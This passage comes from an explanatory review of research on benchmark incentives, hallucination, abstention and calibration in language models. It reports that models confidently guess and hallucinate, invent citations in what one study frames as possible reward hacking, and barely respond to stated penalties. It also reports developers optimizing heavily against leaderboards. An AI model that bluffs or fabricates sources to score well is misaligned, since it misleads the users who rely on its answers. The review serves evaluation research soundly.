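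There are two reasons for caution. First, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite many MATH-500 questions, and even random rewards raise its score, so the extra training may have helped it recall answers as well as understand the task. This is less worrying because the pattern also held on other mathematics tests and for a Llama model. Second, Wang and Heckel took the scores before practice from other teams' papers but measured the scores after practice themselves. A difference in test conditions may explain why the tuned Llama model's MATH-500 score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

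The untuned Llama model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%. The first score was clearly a poor measure of its mathematical ability, but it was accurate enough for someone who wanted to use the model without further training. A large part of the purpose of post-training is to make existing abilities available. A gain in familiarity can therefore be useful, as long as it extends to the requests people make.

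### Leaderboards as a game

If practice raises scores, developers who compete for rank have a reason to do it even if they would all prefer to stop. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, analyzed this competition as a game. The players are the organizer of a leaderboard and several developers. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality and chooses how much effort to spend on practice for the benchmark. Its payoff is

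reward for its rank − cost of its practice.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer can do better by changing only its own effort.

In another invented example, first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and the developer of the weaker model can overtake the stronger one by spending 1 on practice. If nobody is practicing, this developer gains 6 by spending 1, so it practices. The developer of the stronger model then practices enough to retake the lead. They keep outdoing each other until the weaker side would have to spend more than the 6 it would gain from first place, and it gives up. The leader no longer needs its practice and stops paying for it, so a little practice is again enough to overtake it, and the cycle restarts.

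The general proof starts by showing that any stable outcome must rank the models by quality. In such an outcome the weakest model comes last, so its developer gains nothing from practice and does none. The developer of the next model can then beat it without practice and also stops. The same reasoning applies all the way up, so the only possible stable outcome is one in which nobody practices. That outcome is stable only if

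c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

for every rank r below the first. Here eᵣ is the practice that the model in place r needs to overtake the one directly above it, c(eᵣ) is the cost of that practice, and Rᵣ is the reward for place r. If overtaking is worth the cost at even one place in the ranking, the game has no stable outcome.

The abstract says that current benchmarks create games without an equilibrium, but the theorem shows this only under a certain condition. That condition is most plausible where scores are close together and a higher rank brings much more attention, as on nearly solved benchmarks. The proof also excludes strategies in which developers choose their level of effort at random.

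The organizer can move first in this game by giving every model the same training on the test task before evaluation. Chen and colleagues call this tune-before-test, which is the same idea as train-before-test. This training has diminishing returns, so models that have already had a lot of it need much more to overtake each other. With enough shared training, the effort of overtaking outweighs the benefit at every rank. The game then has exactly one stable outcome, in which no developer adds any more of this training and the leaderboard ranks the models by quality.

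To estimate how strong this effect is, the team trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. They fitted a curve to each model's progress. Without shared training, one of the models could overtake the next in 18 steps. After 3,000 shared steps, it would need at least 384,668 more. The second figure is extrapolated from the curves, but the difference is so large that overtaking would still be much harder than before even if the estimate were far off.

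The results rest on several assumptions:

- Each model has a single underlying quality, which all the developers know and the organizer does not.
- Developers care only about rank and cost. The cost of practice rises at least in proportion to the amount, once it starts to rise.
- With equal practice, the better model scores higher. Practice never lowers a score, and its benefits shrink until the score levels off.
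- A weaker model needs more practice than a stronger one to reach a given score, and this difference does not shrink as the target rises.
- Scores contain no random error, and the stronger model wins ties.

Some of these assumptions don't hold for real leaderboards. Scores are noisy, and developers don't know exactly how good their competitors' models are. Chen and colleagues list both as topics for future work. In the game, practice also has no value except a higher rank, so the game can explain why developers would keep practicing, but it can't show whether the practice makes their assistants better or worse.

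The instability depends on the sudden jump in reward from one rank to the next. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied developers who instead want to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. With that goal, a slightly better model wins only slightly more often, so its reward rises only slightly. The researchers proved that a stable outcome exists if the returns on investment diminish strongly enough. In their model, investment also builds real abilities, so developers may keep investing even when the outcome is stable.

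### Tuning on the test set

Developers can also raise a score by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that does best on the test. The textbook rule is to make such choices with a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much harm breaking this rule does.

They trained 36,000 small models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each of 40 combinations of model design and task, they did 30 runs, training 30 versions per run with randomly chosen settings, such as how strongly each training step changes the model. In each run, they then compared the test score of the version that did best on the validation set with that of the version that did best on the test set.

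Choosing models using the test set inflated the average score in all 40 cases, by between 0.08 and 2.81 points. In 35 of them, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Choosing every model this way hardly changed the rankings. They were identical on three tasks, and on each of the other two a single pair of nearly tied models swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier studies by Recht and others, who made new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Scores fell by 3–15%, mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones, but the models largely kept their order.

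This is good evidence that reusing a test set can be fairly harmless when everyone does it to the same degree. But when only one developer did it, 18 of the 40 models could overtake a competitor that had followed the rule. The laboratories that build assistants don't disclose how much they optimize for each benchmark, so outsiders can't assume they all do so equally.

The study also covers a much weaker form of optimization than developers use. Fregonara and colleagues varied only the training settings, but developers of assistants also change the training data and the rewards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found effects several times larger from practice data. The 30 versions in each run were also independent random tries, whereas laboratories that "hillclimb" on benchmarks use each result to decide what to try next. Fregonara and colleagues say this could inflate scores more.

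Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard, just as it inflates the score of the best of several checkpoints. Even a small inflation matters when the leading models are nearly tied. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many test questions.

The small models in the study only choose among a few labels, and the researchers measured only accuracy. An assistant writes whole replies, and two versions with similar scores can differ in how readily they guess or how much they write. Developers can have many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between answers. Picking the top scorer from such a group also means picking its habits, including those the score doesn't measure.

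## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Benchmark scores can select for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. The team, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, published a revised version in Nature in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

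Their argument has four premises. First, a pretrained model makes some false statements. Second, most influential benchmarks use binary grading. Third, under binary grading, a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. Fourth, developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models. It follows that choosing by benchmark scores works against attempts to make models admit ignorance. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, except that students also learn outside school that confident mistakes can harm them.

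A pretrained model can make false statements even if every document in its training data is true. It can learn spelling from regularities in text, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid, provided its probabilities are well calibrated, as pretraining encourages. If 20% of arbitrary facts such as birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should therefore get at least about 20% of them wrong. An assistant can still avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, so the rest of the argument explains why it often guesses instead.

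### Why abstaining never wins

Suppose a question has a limited number of plausible answers and the grading is binary. The proof that abstaining is never the best choice is short:

1. An abstention earns 0 for certain.
2. At least one plausible answer is correct, so the chances that the model gives to the individual answers add up to at least 1.
3. At least one answer therefore has some chance *p* above 0 of being correct.
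4. Giving that answer earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* points on average, which is more than 0.

Even if a question has no correct answer, a guess scores 0, the same as not answering. The proof doesn't depend on how much the model knows. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model that answers "September 10" whenever it is asked for a birthday it hasn't learned. Over 10,000 such questions, it would score about 27 points and give about 9,973 wrong answers, while a model that answered "I don't know" would score zero. The gain is larger on multiple-choice tests. On a test with ten options per question, such as MMLU-Pro, a model that has learned 60% of the answers would average 64% if it picked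 at random on the rest. For every 100 questions, guessing would add 4 points and 36 wrong answers.

### How a penalty changes the choice

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with chance *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

by answering, and 0 by abstaining. Answering is better when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which rearranges to *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

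The threshold *t* is how sure the model has to be before an answer is worth giving. The table shows an example for a model that is 30% sure.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | Abstain |

For this model, abstaining scores better on average than guessing once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Much smaller penalties are enough to stop blind guessing. With ten options, a random pick breaks even at a penalty of 1/9.

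The 2025 preprint incorrectly gives the penalty for a threshold of *t* = 0.75 as 2. The correct value is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) = 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the Nature version. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, an error loses *t* and an abstention earns 0. All three scales lead to the same choices. The paper points out that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident but right 30% of the time will answer at every penalty in the table and lose points at all but the first.

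Some exams for humans have used penalties for errors or partial credit for blanks, including the Indian engineering entrance exam JEE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT. The instructions state the rule, so students can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each use their own test. Together, the four leaderboards included ten benchmarks.

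Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. But WildBench may still score "I don't know" below a reply that contains hallucinations. Its instructions reserve 3–4 for replies that don't help the user in a meaningful way, which probably covers "I don't know", and 5–6 for fair replies with problems such as hallucinations.

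Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that answers every question wrongly still gets a perfect calibration error of zero if it states 0% confidence each time.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the team picked the leaderboards itself. But developers cite these tests in their announcements, and the pattern is hardly in doubt. Some tests do credit uncertainty. HELM's safety leaderboard includes one on social bias where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. The team objects that such tests are few and carry little weight beside the main scores.

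That has begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, and the test now counts toward its main index. According to Artificial Analysis, the test adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero overall. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, equal to the reward for a correct one, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

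### What abstaining costs on SimpleQA

SimpleQA's grader separates wrong answers from missing ones, but developers often use plain accuracy as their headline result, which the test's creators did not intend. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 and earlier on all 4,326 questions to show how judging models by accuracy affects a method that reduces hallucinations.

In this method, the model answers a question twice, independently, then looks at both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". This catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next, as with Kalai's birthday, but not a false answer that the model repeats.

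The table shows each model's results without and then with the method. The first two columns of figures are from the paper, and the last is calculated from them. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus score. For GPT-5, this gives 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44 without the method and 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14 with it.

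| Model | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 1 | Implied share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 30% → 20% |

With the method, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This improves its overall score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 7/30, or about 0.23, of the credit for a right one. But all four models would score lower on an accuracy leaderboard, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

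### Stating the rule in the question

If a benchmark penalizes errors without telling the model, no single level of caution is best for every possible penalty, so developers would disagree about which penalty is right. Kalai and colleagues instead propose open rubrics, which are questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For example, a question might end with a note that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. A question graded on ordinary accuracy would include an instruction to make a best guess even when unsure. The researchers want to add such instructions to existing benchmarks because separate hallucination tests have had little influence.

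With open rubrics, the same method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 with a penalty of 1, and its accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51 with no penalty. A developer no longer has to choose between reducing hallucinations and raising the benchmark score.

Accuracy rises slightly because, when there is no penalty, the model never abstains and picks the better of its two answers. Abstaining itself can't raise accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that one system can do well under both rules if it knows which rule applies, but it doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

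Stating the rule also changed the models' scores when the method was not used. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess. Its results under the ordinary prompt imply that it had declined to answer about a third of the questions, which lowered its accuracy by 9 points.

Two smaller OpenAI models show how accuracy can reverse a ranking.

| Instruction | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
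|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| None | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Always guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Always guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini answers more correctly, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge. Even without instructions, a penalty of just 0.09 per wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini ahead.

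GPT-5-mini was also fairly good at choosing when to abstain. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When instructed to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and got only about 6 more right, which still raised its accuracy score. Assuming the instruction didn't change its other answers, roughly 9% of the added guesses were right.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

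Open rubrics can measure how well a model adjusts to the stakes only if the model responds to them at all. In the SimpleQA study, the four models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Other studies found that models responded even less to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for each wrong answer on grade-school mathematics, medical questions and GPQA. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. The researchers did get smaller models to abstain by including the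 penalty in the training reward.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models' stated confidence gave some indication of when they were likely to be wrong, but that the models didn't use this information in deciding whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, they kept answering even when the penalties for wrong answers were high. When the researchers discarded every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty, the average scores of all ten models improved, though they mostly stayed below zero because the models were also overconfident.

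*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of offering the option to abstain, using 12 versions of four small open models at different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a prompt line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, they barely took the threshold into account.

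A model that abstains often under an open rubric may therefore be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than to the size of the penalty. Evaluators need to vary the penalty and check whether the model's choices change with it. The SimpleQA results suggest that larger models do somewhat better than the ones Moon tested, but the other two studies also tested leading models and found almost no adjustment. One difference is that SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, while those two studies mostly used reasoning problems.

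These results make open rubrics less promising as a quick fix, since stating a penalty in the question isn't enough to make a model cautious. They do not refute the argument about incentives. A model could behave this way because it has learned to answer every question, or because it is poor at using a number in the prompt to make a decision.

### Everyday requests have no stated penalty

People who use an assistant rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and say that ordinary benchmarks without a stated rule are more realistic in this respect. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while an overestimate of how many people an elevator can carry could be dangerous, so an assistant has to infer the stakes from each request. An open rubric removes this part of the task by stating the penalty. GPT-5-mini's results without instructions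 are therefore more relevant to someone who just types a question.

The authors suggest that benchmarks could also hide the penalty from the model and vary it with the context, to test whether the model judges the stakes correctly. Someone would then have to put a number on each kind of harm. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models give only a ranking, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

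Many replies also don't fit the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". "Sometime in autumn" is a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but less precise than the user wanted. A biography may contain twenty correct statements and a false one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their three categories are incomplete, and mention hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking questions as other ways to express uncertainty.

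Clarifying questions matter most when an everyday request leaves out something the assistant needs to know, as when a user asks what to look for in a health plan. Binary grading gives a clarifying question 0, the same score as giving up, and adding a penalty for errors doesn't change that. The penalty discourages bluffing but gives no credit for finding out what the user needs. The argument can explain only some everyday behavior because it was built for questions with one correct answer, and much of what people ask an assistant doesn't have one.

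### From an incentive to a habit

The proof shows which behavior earns the most points, but not that models have learned this behavior from benchmarks. A leaderboard changes a model only if its developer acts on the score. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage developers to build models that guess. In a talk, Vempala (2025) called the work "entirely theoretical". The Nature version added the SimpleQA experiments, but these compare finished models and prompts rather than training one model for accuracy and another for a score with penalties.

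Some released models also don't behave the way accuracy tables reward. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though it scored lower on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions without being prompted to. Artificial Analysis reports hallucination rates of only 4% for two Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience. The companies behind these models face much the same leaderboards, so binary grading alone can't determine how much a model guesses.

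This variation has two possible explanations. Developers may care about more than accuracy and accept a lower score for a more careful model, or they may have started to optimize for the newer tests that penalize errors. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, on an earlier version of the test that isn't strictly comparable. If scores shape behavior, one would expect a fall to 4% after the test became prominent, and such a fall would support the proposal to change the scoring. The public figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

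A low hallucination rate alone also doesn't make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. Even a model that knows very little can reach a low rate by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) addresses the question of cause more directly, through the related habit of inventing sources. The study tested open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, before and after post-training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three models that had only been pretrained.

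A reward for answers that seem well supported seems to have caused this increase, but Naboulsi doesn't claim to have proved it. If the reward was responsible, the increase should have been greatest on the questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. The post-trained models may just have been better at following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi also notes that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes of hallucination but don't separate them in an experiment. To show that the reward causes the behavior, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the behavior changes.

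## What exam-style training does to abstention and calibration

Several teams have changed how they train a model and then measured whether it admits ignorance more or less often. Some report that training for correct answers makes models overconfident, and others that it makes them better judges of their own answers. Much of the apparent conflict disappears when abstention, stated confidence and answer probabilities are treated as separate measures.

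### Abstention, stated confidence and answer probabilities

Suppose a student asks an assistant for the year of a minor treaty. The assistant abstains if it replies that it doesn't know. If it replies "1921" and the student asks how sure it is, it may write "80%", which is its stated confidence. The model also assigned a probability to "1921" when it produced the answer, but the student never sees that probability.

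*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that these signals are not interchangeable. A model can assign accurate probabilities to its answers and still overstate its confidence in words, or the reverse. Users see only the assistant's text, so they depend on abstention and stated confidence.

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and add up, over all bins,

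share of answers in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 45 right, or 75%. On the other 40 it states 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09.

Confidence and accuracy differ by 9 percentage points on average, and the whole error comes from the answers the model seemed surest of.

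A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence is uninformative. This model gets 69 questions right, so if it stated 69% every time, its ECE would be zero, but users could no longer tell which answers were more likely to be right. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The overconfident model scores 0.58, while one that always states 69% scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins.

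### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) changed what the reward covered and measured the resulting behavior. The research on invented citations lacked this kind of experiment.

The team used RLVR to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 math competition problems, including some from AIME. As usual in RLVR, only a correct final answer earned a reward. The team then counted how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions: 600 math word problems, 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable and people had checked.

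Omitting a few words can make a question unanswerable. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the numbers could start at 10, 18 or 27 instead, making the erased number 40, 21 or 37. Given the problem without those words, a model trained with standard RLVR assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

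Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. The other three models' refusal rates also fell, though each of the four models had averaged only 20% or less across the tests before training. The team calls this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

In further runs, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions that earned the reward only for a refusal. The table compares the models after standard RLVR and after RLVR on this mixture. The first three numeric columns show the share of unanswerable questions the models refused.

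| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Competition problems | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |

This is strong evidence that the reward shapes abstention in models of this size. The training algorithm and nine-tenths of the problems were the same in both runs, but three of the four models went from almost never refusing unanswerable questions to refusing most of them. The loss of abstention therefore comes from training that never rewards it, not from reinforcement learning itself.

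The loss in accuracy was mostly small, but it reached 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. It also grew with the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. When they made up half the data, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model's behavior barely changed with a 10% share, and it needed 30% to refuse reliably.

The test setup limits how far these results apply to everyday use. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" in a set format if the model didn't know the answer, and only that exact phrase counted as a refusal. The near-zero refusal rates after standard training are striking because the models ignored an option they were explicitly given. But a model that pointed out the missing information in other words would have counted as answering. The high refusal rates after the mixture were also measured only with prompts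 that offered the phrase.

The 99% refusal rate on factual questions is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues see it as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because the models had trained only on mathematics. But all five tests of answerable questions were also mathematical, so a model that had started to refuse nearly every factual question, answerable or not, would have produced the same result.

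The training data also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had rewritten and judged 87% of them to be properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded refusals to answer solvable problems.

Some evidence suggests the harm extends beyond question answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a result by Yin that links reinforcement learning on GSM8K to hallucinations in tool use, where a model calls other programs. The paper attributes this result to the same cause, because GSM8K's reward is zero for any reply without a matching number.

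### What each training stage does

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, using 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made questions from GSM8K, GPQA and part of MMLU unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

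A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out what was missing, which is closer to what a user would want than a fixed phrase. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Tülu 3 provides the team's most useful comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. SFT and preference training made the model abstain more often in most kinds of cases where it should. RLVR, which rewarded correct mathematics and following checkable instructions, then reduced abstention. Both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions showed this pattern.

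Each copy continues from the one before, so the drop must come from the RLVR stage and not from differences in pretraining. The comparison covers only one training recipe and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the practice problems. But its result agrees with the hallucination tax finding, where the researchers did change the reward.

SFT can also do harm. On questions with missing context, such as the one about the dog, Tülu's abstention fell sharply during SFT, before RLVR began rewarding correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this happened because the SFT examples included few such questions. This matters for assistants because everyday requests often leave out context.

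The paper's most quoted result, that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average, comes from a different comparison, of two reasoning models (s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B) with the ordinary assistants their developers started from. Both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' worked solutions, so the result is direct evidence about SFT on exam-style reasoning but only indirect evidence about RLVR. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it, and they sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

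Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy, while abstention stayed flat on one mathematics test and fell on another. The same experiment on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested the same newer models with reasoning switched on and off. It asked them about items that the developers of the game Minecraft added after the models were trained, such as copper horse armor. When the models had no access to documents, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points across 13 models. The drop was statistically significant for eight of them, and no model improved significantly.

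More than half of the lost abstentions became claims that the item didn't exist. Models sometimes made such claims even with documents in the prompt. For example, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on said that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item and would therefore give 0 armor points, when it gives 4. The drop in abstention depends on counting these denials as errors, and the prompt never warned the models that the game might have changed. With relevant documents in the prompt, reasoning made no clear difference on average. The model's weights were the same with reasoning on and off, so the experiment measures the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of training.

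According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, and hallucinated on 33%. Its predecessor, o1, answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. OpenAI had trained both models with reinforcement learning, and the models differ in many ways, so the figures don't identify the cause of the change.

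### Confidence before and after post-training

The best-known evidence on answer probabilities is older and comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compared the probabilities the model gave to the options on part of MMLU with how often those options were correct. The pretrained model's probabilities matched almost exactly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. Post-training made the error about ten times larger, at 0.074.

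A simple calculation shows why training on rewards can have this effect. Suppose that, given what a model knows, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Pretraining encourages the model to match these chances. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it will be right with a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If answer A has a 60% chance of being right, a model is right most often when it always answers A. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A toward 100%. This makes the model more accurate but its answer probabilities less informative.

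The same logic applies to other rewards. GPT-4's post-training relied on human preferences, so its loss of calibration isn't evidence against exam scores in particular. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the chat format contributes, since models tuned to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

Outsiders can't tell how much this still applies to leading models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

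Reasoning models look better when judged by the confidence they state. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The researchers credit the reasoning itself, in which a model tries alternatives and goes back over its steps. Ordinary models' calibration also improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

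This finding is compatible with the losses in abstention. Yoon and colleagues asked models for a confidence level on questions that had answers, while AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines questions that have none. A model can accurately report that it is 55% sure when asked, and otherwise present the same answer as fact. In experiments with penalties, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found this kind of gap between the confidence models state and the decisions they make. More accurate confidence levels help users only if they ask for them or the assistant offers them.

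### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a reward for correct answers doesn't teach a model to report its confidence, developers can reward that too. Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method, called RLCR, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

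If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² with probability 1 − *p*. The average simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only if the model states its true chance of being right, so a model that exaggerates its confidence loses points. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.24. The first term grows with *p*, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate credit for correctness, it could avoid every penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

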